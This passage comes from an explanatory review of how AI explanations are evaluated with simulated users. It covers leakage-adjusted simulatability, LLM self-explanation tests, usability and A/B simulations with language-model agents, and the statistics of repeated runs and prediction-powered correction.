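|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 80 (100%) | 60 (75%) | +25 points |
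| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 (50%) | 12 (60%) | −10 points |

Overall, the rationales raise accuracy by 18 points, from 72 to 90 percent. The adjusted score is (25 − 10) ÷ 2 = 7.5 points, because rationales that don't give away the answer mislead the officer and lower accuracy by 10 points.

Something similar happened in one experiment where models had to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Given one model's explanations, T5 predicted 93.7 percent of that model's outputs, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points because the explanations that didn't leak the output tended to mislead T5. Explanations written by people scored +4.3.

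Leakage isn't always a fault. By this test, about 97 percent of the human explanations for the sentence task leaked, and about 85 percent of those for a set of common-sense questions. But when only a few explanations don't leak, half of the score depends on those few. The best score on the sentence task was 6.7 points, with a margin of error of 4.5.

Three of the researchers did T5's task on 600 items to compare it with people. They agreed with T5 about leakage 78 percent of the time, although it missed a fifth of the explanations they considered leaking. They agreed less about whether an explanation helped (a rank correlation of 0.29). In 159 cases, T5 predicted the output incorrectly from the input alone but correctly with the explanation. The explanation made the same difference to people in only 50 of those cases. Often people could already predict the output from the input, so a weak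 simulated user can make an explanation look more useful than it would be to people.

The adjusted score would correct only one of the problems with ConSim. Subtracting the accuracy with the input alone removes the credit language models get for classifying biographies by themselves. But the leakage check would miss classes-as-concepts, because "Class_0 means surgeon" reveals the model's output only in combination with the biography. The adjusted score would therefore count it as a useful explanation.

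### When language models explain themselves

Another way to limit leakage is to test an explanation on questions other than the one it explains. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) does this with language models' explanations of their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The reader's prediction is right if the model gives that answer, even though penguins can't fly.

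In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was sensible and correct, but it gave the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer related questions.

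To measure this, Chen, Zhong and colleagues had language models write up to ten follow-up questions for each explanation. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers discarded those for which it didn't. They calculated two scores from the rest:

precision = share of predicted answers that match the model's actual answers

generality = 1 − average similarity between the follow-up questions

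If an explanation implies answers to six of ten follow-up questions and the model gives five of those six answers, the explanation's precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 83 percent. Generality measures whether an explanation applies to many different questions or only to near-copies of the original question.

The explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 percent on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would achieve about 50 percent. Reasoning a model wrote before its answer was not much better than a justification it wrote afterwards. Precision didn't correlate with how convincing people found an explanation, so training models to produce explanations people like may not make the explanations more accurate.

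Chen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could replace the people making the predictions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.49, almost the same as the 0.50 between people. On a harder task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.30, compared with 0.27 between people. GPT-3 did much worse, at 0.34 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.06 on the harder task. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other, but people didn't agree closely.

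This experiment had no condition without explanations. A reader who knows only the model's first answer can often guess its answer to a similar question, so 80 percent precision doesn't show that the explanation helped.

### Twenty-eight volunteers and two language models

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Its 28 student volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then made the predictions again with GPT-4's explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 14 more correct answers in 700. This increase could easily be chance, and some of it may come from seeing the questions twice.

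The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 as simulated users on a larger set of questions. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 15 for GPT-4.1. As with T5, the weaker model gained more.

But people had to answer every question, whereas the language models could decline, and the researchers counted declining as a wrong answer. For example, GPT-4.1 attempted 59 percent of the follow-up questions written by GPT-3.5 without GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, and 80 percent with them. With the explanations, its accuracy rose from 48.8 to 69.3 percent on all these questions, but only from 82.6 to 86.8 percent on those it attempted. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69 to 79 percent. The scoring rule therefore accounts for about half of the 20-point gain.

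The researchers also compared several ways of changing a question: adding background facts, replacing a word ("a car" became "a sports car"), changing a quantifier ("all birds" became "some birds") and reversing an assumption ("If there were no king of France but a president instead…"). The table shows accuracy without and with explanations, and how often GPT-4.1 made the same prediction as people. GPT-4.1's accuracy is given only for step-by-step explanations, because the published figures for explanations written after the answer include an accuracy higher than the share of questions attempted.

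| Follow-up question | People's accuracy | GPT-4.1's accuracy | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added facts | 76% → 82% | 82% → 83% | 66% → 48% |
| Replaced word | 76% → 80% | 35% → 50% | 60% → 48% |
| Reversed assumption | 36% → 40% | 53% → 72% | 34% → 60% |
| Changed quantifier | 82% → 84% | 33% → 56% | 72% → 52% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% → 47% | 66% → 81% | 44% → 54% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% → 58% | 60% → 78% | 64% → 74% |
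| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% → 54% | 49% → 69% | 56% → 60% |

People gained most from explanations on questions with added facts, where GPT-4.1 gained least. The differences in people's gains across question types are too small to establish a ranking, but they give no reason to think that GPT-4.1's gains indicate which questions explanations help people answer.

Averaged over all seven kinds of question, GPT-4.1 made the same prediction as people 57 percent of the time, with and without explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people 60 percent of the time without explanations and 59 percent with them. Random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time. These results are much less encouraging than the earlier one for GPT-4, but the tasks differ. Chen and colleagues trained their participants to judge what an explanation implies and tested them before they could take part, while the volunteers could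 predict the answers however they liked.

The volunteers' comments show that people also succeed without using explanations. When a follow-up question closely resembled the original, many expected the same answer, and the explanation added little. Volunteers did best with explanations that stated a rule they could apply to the new question.

Explanations made both people and language models more willing to commit to an answer. The language models declined fewer questions, and the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, although their accuracy barely changed. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous.

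## Can simulation compare interfaces as well as explanations?

Some of the volunteers made mistakes because one detail in an explanation caught their attention. An interface's layout, colours and wording also direct attention, but many simulated users receive none of these. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave presentation and interface design out of SimEvals. XAIsim2real gives its simulated user human limits, but Nofshin and colleagues used it to compare properties of explanations, not ways of displaying them.

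### Three numbers in three forms

The bank could show Maria's attributions as a table, as a bar chart with a number on each bar, or as a sentence: "Debt lowered Maria's score by 12 points and income by 4, while her years in the job raised it by 2." A reader can get the same three numbers from each format. SimEvals would turn each format into the same row of numbers, so a trained classifier would get the same score each time.

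Loan officers might not. A column of figures is easy to add up, a long bar is hard to miss, and an officer in a hurry may stop halfway through the sentence. (If the sentence said only that the bank refused Maria "mainly because of her debt", it would leave out information, and a classifier could detect the loss.)

Now suppose the screen shows Maria's score of 42 and her debt attribution, and the officer has to click a button to see the other two attributions. Without clicking, the officer can work out what cutting Maria's debt payments would do but has to guess what a raise would do, even though the interface contains everything needed to answer both questions.

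A simulated user for comparing interfaces needs a model of what a person can make out on the screen, where they look first, how long each step takes, what they click, and when they decide they have seen enough. Researchers in human-computer interaction were studying these questions long before language models.

### Counting clicks and pauses

Card, Moran and Newell published the keystroke-level model in 1980. It estimates how long a practised person takes to carry out a known series of steps by adding up standard times:

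- pressing a key or mouse button: 0.2 seconds for an average typist
- pointing at something with the mouse: 1.1 seconds
- moving a hand between mouse and keyboard: 0.4 seconds
- pausing to prepare mentally for the next step: 1.35 seconds
- waiting for the computer: however long it takes

Suppose one layout shows all three attributions next to the "approve" and "refuse" buttons, and another makes the officer click each feature's name to see its attribution. The officer's hand is already on the mouse, and the page responds instantly.

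| Step | All visible | Behind clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the attributions | 0 s | 1.35 + 3 × (1.1 + 0.2) = 5.25 s |
| Choose an answer | 1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2 = 2.65 s | 2.65 s |
| Total | 2.65 s | 7.9 s |

This assumes that the officer pauses once and then makes the three clicks as a single routine. An officer who pauses before each click needs another 2.7 seconds, for a total of 10.6. The model's rules for placing pauses leave some room for judgement, so the analyst has to decide which is more realistic. Still, 5 to 8 extra seconds per file is a lot compared with the 7 to 16 seconds that explanations added per transaction in the fraud study.

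Card and his colleagues tested the model on 28 people doing 14 tasks on 10 systems, including text editors and graphics programs. Its typical error was about 21 percent of the predicted time. That is accurate enough to distinguish the two layouts above, but probably not two layouts that differ by a single click.

For evaluating explanations, the model's bigger limitation is that it leaves out reading and reasoning. It assumes that the officer already knows what to do and makes no mistakes, so it can account for the clicks needed to reveal a −12 but not for the effort of working out what −12 means. ACT-R, a more detailed theory of human cognition, also simulates memory, attention and learning. Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) object in *Agent A/B* that such models take a lot of expert labour and generalise poorly to open-ended tasks such as online shopping.

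### Working out when a person would stop

An analyst using the keystroke-level model writes down the user's steps, while a researcher using computational rationality tries to derive them. The researcher specifies what the user wants, how much time or effort each action takes, and what the user's eyes, hands and memory can do. The researcher then calculates the best behaviour within those limits and predicts that the user will behave that way.

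Suppose an officer has seen two of Maria's attributions and has an 80 percent chance of answering correctly. Seeing the third would raise this to 95 percent. The officer should look at it if

gain in accuracy × value of a right answer > seconds needed × cost of a second

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points and each second spent loses 0.5. Seeing the third attribution lowers the officer's error rate from 20 percent to 5, which gains an average of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points. If revealing it takes 2.65 seconds, the officer loses 1.3 points by looking, so he looks. If a clumsier layout makes it take 4 seconds, he would lose 2 points, so he answers without it. The slower layout therefore causes more errors, even though it contains the same information and nobody misreads anything. An analyst using the keystroke-level model would have had to decide in advance whether the officer clicks.

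Real interfaces offer too many possible actions for this sort of calculation, so researchers let the simulated user find a good strategy by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (Gao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026) credits the underlying theory to Oulasvirta and colleagues and lists later models of typing, menu navigation and selecting objects in virtual reality. The closest work to an attribution chart is probably *Chartist* (Shi and colleagues, 2025), which simulates people's eye movements as they look up a value or find the largest one on a chart. All of these tasks are quick and have a clear goal, which is much less true of judging whether to trust a loan model.

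This method can also become circular, because a researcher who sets the penalties after seeing what people did can make almost any behaviour look optimal. If the penalty for each second is 0.6 points instead of 0.5, the officer in the example stops early even with the faster layout, because the total penalty for looking is then 1.6 points. A fair test would estimate the penalties on one interface and use them to predict behaviour on another.

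### Sending language models to the shops

Language models avoid much of this work because they can operate an ordinary web page without anyone describing the task in detail. Since 2025, researchers have used them as simulated users in usability tests, which are meant to show where people get stuck, and in A/B tests, which compare how different customers respond to two versions of a page. *UXAgent* (2025) presents its simulated users as a way to pilot a usability study before involving real participants.

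Lu and colleagues sent 1,000 simulated customers, each with an invented biography, to Amazon's website. Half saw the usual list of search filters, and half saw a shorter one without the less relevant options. A program reduced each page to a text description, a language model chose an action such as searching or clicking on a product, and the program carried it out. With the shorter list, 414 of 500 simulated customers bought something, compared with 403 of 500 with the full list. Lu and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant and in the same direction as in a parallel experiment with two million real customers.

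This is weak evidence. A standard chi-squared test on 414 and 403 purchases out of 500 gives a statistic of about 0.8, not the published 5.51, and a difference that small could easily be chance. A single comparison also has an even chance of going in the right direction by luck. With the full list, the simulated customers took about 6 actions per session, compared with 16 for real ones, and bought more often. The program that described the pages was also designed to remove visual clutter, which is one of the main reasons a long list of filters might bother a person.

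In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test at Shopify, which hosts online shops. They collected 50 cases in which a shop had changed its visual theme, and excluded those where a change in prices, products or promotions would have dominated the result. For each shop, they built 600 simulated customers from records of how its real visitors behaved. The simulated customers browsed both versions of the shop using a text outline and a screenshot of each page. In 77 percent of the shops, the share of simulated customers who added something to their basket moved in the same direction as it had for real customers (95 percent confidence interval 66 to 87). The correlation between the simulated and real changes was 0.55.

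They also repeated the test without screenshots, which is nearly a test of whether the simulated users respond to presentation at all. Agreement fell to 70 percent, with an interval of 58 to 82. The difference was only three or four shops, so it's hard to say whether seeing the page helped. Most of the success evidently didn't depend on the screenshots, perhaps because a new theme also changes the order and structure of the text. Removing the customers' behavioural profiles lowered agreement much further, to 44 percent.

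A figure like 77 percent needs a baseline. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) used simulated customers to predict the results of 67 past Amazon tests of marketing banners. The simulation got the direction right 70 percent of the time. Always predicting that the new banner would do better was right 57 percent of the time, and they estimate that repeating a test with real customers would give the same direction only 69 percent of the time. The standard error of the simulation's accuracy is 6 points, so the simulation could be about as good as a second real experiment or hardly better than always picking the new banner. Hut and Masoero conclude that the agreement isn't clear evidence of any predictive signal.

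The simulated effects were also several times too large. Hut and Masoero corrected this in 16 of the tests. They simulated customers' behaviour in the period before the experiment, for which the real outcomes were known, and adjusted the simulation to match. This reduced the squared error about 77-fold. But most banners had very little effect, so a forecast of no effect would also have had a small error.

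### Problems found, missed and invented

Designers usually want to know what is wrong with a page as well as which version works better. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, used 12 studies in which 3,431 people looked at a picture of an interface and clicked where they would go first to complete a task. They gave GPT-4.1 the same pictures and tasks, plus a written list of the places it could click, because it couldn't locate things on the screen accurately.

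GPT-4.1's most popular choice matched people's in 71 percent of the 45 tasks, but the pattern of clicks differed significantly in 53 percent. People clicked on an average of 9 different places per task, and the model on 5.4. The model usually put most of its clicks on one element whose label was related to the task. People sometimes confused labels that looked similar but meant different things, or clicked on banners that weren't links, and the model rarely reproduced these mistakes. A simulation could similarly fail to show that loan officers would read a chart backwards.

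The model's comments described faults that couldn't have existed, such as slow loading in a still picture, and praised icons that weren't there. They called one page "family-friendly", apparently because the task had mentioned a family. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning spread its clicks more widely but matched people no better. These results came from asking for the clicks of a whole group at once. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 simulate participants one at a time, almost all of them clicked on the same place, and the pattern differed from people's in 96 percent of tasks. All three researchers work for UXtweak, which runs a user research platform, so they have a commercial interest in simulated participants doing badly, just as Shopify has a commercial interest in simulated participants doing well.

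Gao and colleagues tested whether language models notice faults deliberately added to websites. They had a coding program build copies of popular websites and damage some of them, for example by removing feedback after a click or making an action impossible to undo. The models explored each site and scored its usability. Without special training, some did worse than chance at scoring intact sites above damaged ones, and the others did only slightly better. Training on pairs of intact and damaged sites helped, but the best model still made many mistakes.

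Gao and colleagues separated complaints with no basis from complaints about problems the model had caused. For example, a delay in the software controlling the mouse could make the model miss a button, and its report would then list this as a fault in the site. A designer who reads only the final report can't tell the difference. People aren't a perfect standard either, since 17 participants with design experience agreed only weakly about which of two undamaged sites was easier to use.

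More capable models won't necessarily simulate users better. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), a language model completed more tasks in mobile apps than people did, took better routes and reported fewer navigation problems. It could also refer back to every screen it had visited, whereas people had to rely on memory. These differences make the model poor at detecting screens that people find confusing.

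### How much of this concerns explanations?

No published study seems to have directly tested whether simulation can compare interfaces. Such a test would put identical attributions into two interfaces, try both on simulated users and on people, and check whether the same interface performs better with both groups. Kenny and colleagues' version of the EXMOS study comes closest, but its dashboards differed in content as well as layout, and it reduced them to text and a still image.

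The human data for the experiment may already exist. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) surveys 53 publications on explanation interfaces, all chosen because they involved people. A researcher could repeat some of those studies with simulated users if the original screens are still available and the study changed only the interface, but many studies changed something else too. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), another survey, describes a comparison between a fixed explanation and one in which people could edit a student's profile and watch the prediction change. Each edit reveals another of the model's outputs, so the interactive version also provides more information, and how much more depends on which edits people try.

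For explanation chatbots, the nearest evidence comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people who brought the same 165 tasks to a chatbot. The simulated customers were more alike and more cooperative than the real ones, giving more information at the start and objecting less when the conversation went wrong. A simulated loan officer who states the applicant, the feature and the proposed change in the first message would make almost any explanation chatbot look good, whereas a real officer might type "why not her?" and give up after one unhelpful reply.

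The bias can also make a chatbot look worse. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), chatbots made output errors (omissions or mistakes) at a rate of 31.4 percent with simulated users, compared with 12.2 to 23.6 percent with people. A team that relied on simulated users to find errors could therefore fix the wrong ones.

### Speed, understanding and reliance

Most of these methods predict what people do on a screen and how long it takes. An explanation interface can do well on both measures without helping people make better decisions. Even a simulation that perfectly predicted how much the explanations slowed the fraud analysts down would not have shown how confident they were or how good their decisions were.

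To measure understanding, a researcher has to add questions with known answers, such as what the loan model would do if Maria got a raise. A language model can answer these from a screenshot, but it may also use prior knowledge, so the test needs a version of the screen without the explanation for comparison.

Trust is harder, because researchers often measure it with ratings, and simulated ratings seem to be too uniform and too favourable. In Kuric and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1's ratings peaked at the highest or second-highest point on the scale for every question. People's ratings varied much more between questions and were mostly negative for some. In the customer service study, language models often rated the chatbot more favourably than people did.

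Relying on a model well means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose the loan model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and officers follow it in 90 cases with either of two interfaces. With the first, they follow all 80 correct outputs and overrule 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 90 good decisions. With the second, they follow 72 correct outputs and overrule only 2 wrong ones, so they make 74. A simulation that predicted only how often officers click "accept" would give both interfaces the same score.

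## What do repeated runs establish?

Simulations are easy to repeat, so researchers who use language models often collect hundreds or thousands of answers for each explanation. The resulting averages are precise but can still rank the explanations incorrectly. The conclusions that the extra runs support depend on what changes between runs.

### Seeds, test items and people

A bank that tests an attribution chart on simulated loan officers could vary the random seed, the test items or the people. Changing the seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, means sending the same prompt again and getting a new answer. Changing the test items means asking about applicants other than Maria. Changing the people means finding out how other officers read the chart, which requires real officers.

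If the bank asks about ten files a thousand times each, it has 10,000 answers but only ten files. A chart that happens to suit those files will look good no matter how often the bank repeats the questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1973 argument by Clark that experimenters should treat their test items as a sample, because they usually want to draw conclusions about other items of the same kind.

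In the teaching test of Kenny and colleagues' benchmark, each of the 300 answers per condition was to a different question, but in the engagement test, each language model answered the same six prompts 77 times. The researchers point out that these are not 77 participants. For three of the 14 models, the confidence interval for the engagement score had no width. Gemma 3 27B, one of the three, scored 0.67 with an interval from 0.67 to 0.67. Running the model again would hardly ever change its score, although a new group of people might.

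### A thousand answers from one officer

The law of total variance splits the variation in people's answers into two parts:

variance of all answers = average variance within a person + variance between people's averages

Suppose half of the bank's officers answer 90 percent of questions about the loan model correctly and the other half answer 50 percent correctly. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance within a person is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the better officers and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the others, which averages 0.17. Each officer's average is 0.2 away from the overall average of 0.7, so the variance between people is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total variance is 0.21.

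More answers from the same officers reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the 0.17. The table shows the standard error of the estimated average for three ways of collecting 1,000 answers.

| Officers | Answers from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.5 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 points |

A language model with a fixed prompt is like the single officer. A thousand runs measure the model's average precisely, but they don't bring it closer to the officers' average. Matching the total variance wouldn't help either, because a model that answers each question correctly with 70 percent probability also has a variance of 0.21, and none of it comes from differences between people.

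Raising the temperature makes a language model's answers more varied, but *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) warns that this variation probably falls short of real differences between people. It says that language models predict which answers each test item gets, but not which people give them. Describing different people in the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. *AI as Respondent* gave language models the profiles of real survey respondents and had the models rate descriptions of families. The models broadly reproduced the direction and order of the effects, but the variance of their ratings was 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people.

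This matters even to a bank that uses simulation only to plan a user study. The number of participants needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the variance. If the simulated ratings have a variance of 1.5 but the officers' ratings have a variance of 2.5, the bank will recruit only 60 percent of the people it needs.

### When errors leave the order intact

Kenny and colleagues state a condition under which a simulated user that is wrong about every average still puts two explanations in the right order. If μ is the average result for people and ε is the simulation's error for that explanation, the simulated average is μ + ε, and the order survives whenever

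|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

The difference between the language model's errors on the two explanations has to be smaller than the difference between people's results with them. An error that affects both explanations equally cancels out. For example, if the model is 20 points more accurate than people with either explanation, the gap between the explanations doesn't change.

In the blood alcohol study, people scored 63.6 percent after counterfactual explanations and 61.4 percent after causal ones, a gap of 2.2 points. Suppose a simulated user overestimates the counterfactual score by 1 point and the causal score by 4. Over many runs, it would average 64.6 and 65.4 percent, and so rank the causal explanations higher.

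With 300 independent runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 points, so the simulation would give the wrong order about 58 percent of the time and the right one, by luck, about 42 percent. With 300,000 runs per arm, the standard error falls to 0.12 points. The simulated difference of 0.8 points is then more than six standard errors from zero, so the wrong order looks certain.

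The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Errors of +4 points for counterfactual explanations and +1 for causal ones would still differ by 3 points, but would widen the gap to 5.2 points instead of reversing it.

A researcher can't check the condition from the simulation alone, because both the errors and the gap depend on the human results. Comparing clearly different explanations, as Kenny and colleagues advise, should widen the gap, but the errors may differ more too. A language model may add up a column of attributions much more reliably than an officer, yet read a plain sentence about as well. It would then overestimate how well officers do with the attributions but not with the sentence. Two settings of SHAP should produce more similar errors, which may partly make up for their smaller gap.

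The size of the gap between two conditions seems to matter more. Across Kenny and colleagues' 26 pairs of conditions, it had a correlation of 0.54 with the share of models that got the order right. Hullman and colleagues describe an experiment by Manning and others in which a language model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects on people's behaviour in social situations. Both mistakes were on smaller effects.

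### Agreement with its own ranking

To find out how many runs are needed, Kenny and colleagues drew random samples of different sizes from their existing responses. For each sample, they counted how many pairs of explanations had the same order as in the model's full results. For the recourse test, they checked the sign of a correlation instead. On average, samples of 100 recovered 93.4 percent of the orders and samples of 300 recovered 96.7 percent.

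These figures measure the model's agreement with itself, so the simulated user that reverses the blood alcohol result would still recover its own order almost perfectly with enough runs. In the benchmark, Gemma 4 31B needed the fewest samples to settle on a ranking, but its ranking in the teaching test scored only 0.5 against the ranking from people, with an interval from 0.5 to 0.5. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among the slowest to settle and had the third-highest overall agreement with people.

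The figures may also overstate how well the order of the models would hold in new runs. The engagement test has only 77 sets of responses per model, so a sample of 300 repeats each set about four times. Larger samples necessarily approach the full results, even if 77 new sets would have produced a different order.

Kenny and colleagues call 100 runs a practical starting point, not a validated requirement. They advise researchers to keep adding runs until the confidence intervals either separate the explanations or show that any difference is too small to matter, and to adjust for the number of times they check the results. Without that adjustment, a researcher who checks after every batch and stops at the first clear difference will too often find one that is due to chance.

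### What changes between one study and the next

Someone who repeats the simulation later may use a slightly different prompt. Kenny and colleagues tested the effect of rewording on GPT-5 mini by having another language model replace one to five words of each prompt with synonyms. The most common answer stayed the same in 148 of 150 combinations of question and condition, which is reassuring for single answers. But the share of questions answered "1" changed by 0.4 to 3.3 points, depending on the condition, and a 3.3-point shift in one condition's accuracy could reverse a gap of 2.2 points. The test covered only one model and one rewording of each prompt.

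Settings can matter much more. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people's answers to two questionnaires, one about whether the world is just and one about feelings towards racial groups. The real correlation between the two was 0.26. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 came closest, at 0.24. With everything else the same, its estimate was −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and zero at 0.5.

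Companies also update the models they offer online, sometimes under the same name, and eventually withdraw them. Kenny and colleagues list exact versions for 12 of their 14 models, but give "NA" for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, so nobody else can be sure of running the same ones. They included five models that anyone can download and keep, but repeating a run on one of these requires the same compressed version of the file, because compression can alter the answers.

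Kenny and colleagues also published the raw responses, so other researchers can check the scoring even after the model is no longer available. Cummins did this for a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, recalculating its main result from GPT-3's original answers. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) proposes packaging study protocols as reusable programs, which would make it easier to repeat a simulation exactly. The paper notes that any claim about people would still need evidence that the simulated answers correspond to theirs.

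### Choosing a simulator after seeing the results

Suppose two explanations are equally useful to loan officers, and each of five independent simulated users is equally likely to favour either one. A researcher who invented one of the explanations has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one simulated user that favours it. If the researcher reported only the result from that simulated user, it would look like the result of a fair test.

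Choosing the simulated user that best matches an earlier user study is more defensible, but luck affects that choice too. If 14 simulated users each ranked three explanations at random, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one matched the study's ranking exactly. That simulated user would still have only a one in six chance of ranking the next three explanations correctly.

Cummins shows that such choices can change a result substantially. He tried 252 combinations of model, settings, background information and question format on the two questionnaires, and the estimated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. He then repeated part of the study by Argyle and colleagues, who had used a language model to reproduce the pattern of relationships among answers to an American election survey. Their simulated pattern had a correlation of 0.72 with the real one. Cummins tried 66 alternatives,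 and across the 53 that produced usable data, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Cummins also tested whether a good match carries over to new people. With the questionnaires, he picked the combination that best matched a random half of the participants. Its error was 0.003 in that half and 0.381 in the other. About half of the increase came from a difference between the two groups of people, whose real correlations were 0.17 and 0.36. With the election survey, which had 500 respondents, the score of the best combination fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Small human samples therefore make it easy to choose the wrong simulated user, and most user studies of explanations are closer in size to the questionnaire data. Cummins studied survey answers, so the size of the problem may differ for tasks with right and wrong answers.

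A bank can limit this bias by using one group of officers to choose its model, prompt and settings, and another group to test them. Cummins recommends registering the plan in advance and publishing the results for every reasonable combination of settings. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends similar checks on the prompt's wording and the descriptions of simulated people, and reports that researchers rarely do these checks. Choosing test items needs the same care, because XAIsim2real's user study favoured items on which the simulation had already shown an effect.

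### Correcting the simulation with real answers

A researcher can measure the errors on a small group of people and correct for them, rather than hope that they cancel. This correction can still be needed when accuracy is high. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and others in which a language model predicted people's labels with 90 percent accuracy. When the researchers analysed the predictions as if they were real labels, their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time, because the remaining errors weren't spread evenly.

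Prediction-powered inference is a general method for making the correction. The language model predicts the answers of the people in the study, and also those of a much larger group from the same population whom nobody has tested. For an average, the estimate is

estimate = human average − λ × (average prediction for the people tested − average prediction for the larger group)

Suppose 200 officers each answer one question and 62 percent are right. The language model predicts that 70 percent of these officers will be right, and it predicts correct answers in 74 percent of another 2,000 pairings of officer and question. The first prediction is 8 points too high, but the gap between the two predictions indicates that the 200 officers happened to be a slightly weaker group or to get harder questions. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 − (70 − 74) = 66 percent. With λ = 0.5, it is 64 percent, and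 with λ = 0, it stays at 62 percent because the method doesn't use the predictions.

The researcher chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible, and the best value depends on how closely the predictions follow individual answers. If r is the correlation between them, n is the number of people tested and N is the size of the larger group, the estimate is as precise as one from

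n ÷ (1 − r² × N ÷ (N + n))

people without any predictions. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. For the 200 officers, it works out as follows:

| Correlation r | With 2,000 predictions | With unlimited predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 218 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 259 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 361 | 392 |

Making more than 2,000 predictions adds very little precision, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 people. The correlation between the predictions and the officers' answers matters far more, and it is zero for a simulated user that reproduces only the officers' overall average. To raise it, the simulated user has to predict either which officers will be right or which questions they will find hard. Predicting the hard questions helps only if the study samples its questions from a larger set. If every officer answers the same fixed questions, the choice of questions adds no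 random error to correct.

### From one average to a comparison

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, apply prediction-powered inference to experiments. In a mixed-subjects design, the researcher assigns real participants to the explanations at random and corrects the simulated result for each explanation separately:

corrected result = simulated result for the larger group + (human result − simulated result for the people tested)

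This is the estimate with λ = 1, and it can correct the reversed order in the blood alcohol example. Suppose the simulated results for the larger group are 65.0 percent for counterfactual explanations and 65.5 percent for causal ones. The simulated user overestimated the results of the people tested by 1 point for counterfactual explanations and 4 points for causal ones. Subtracting these errors gives 64.0 and 61.5 percent, which puts counterfactual explanations first again.

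The correction removes the simulation's bias but leaves much of the noise in the human data. With 300 people per arm answering one question each, the standard error of the human difference is about 4 points. Predictions that correlate at 0.5 with the human answers could reduce it to about 3.4, which is still too large to establish a 2-point gap. To detect that gap 80 percent of the time, a researcher would need about 7,600 people per arm without predictions and at least 5,700 with them.

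*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a software guide by van Loon and Kanopka (2026), describes a more precise version in which the language model predicts each person's answer under both conditions. A person's general ability at the task then largely cancels out of the difference between the two predictions. In their example, a researcher has $5,000, and each person costs $5 and each prediction one cent. Spending everything on 1,000 people gives a standard error of 0.060, whereas 970 people and predictions for another 7,500 give 0.043. Reaching that precision without predictions would take about 1,900 people.

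But these data are invented. The predictions are the outcomes with noise added, which produces correlations of about 0.77 and 0.64. Real gains have been much smaller. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas and reached an effective sample size of at most 11,275. For a simple average, this would correspond to a correlation of about 0.35. In two social surveys, Krsteski and others found gains of up to 14 percent. The gains are limited partly because people sometimes answer the same question differently on another day.

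### When the correction saves participants

The people tested and the larger group have to come from the same population, and the researcher has to produce both sets of predictions in the same way. A bank that tests junior officers and simulates senior ones would correct for the wrong errors. The language model also can't have learned from the answers used for the correction. If the bank adjusts its prompt until the predictions fit those answers, the errors will look smaller than they are, so it needs to adjust the prompt using answers from other people.

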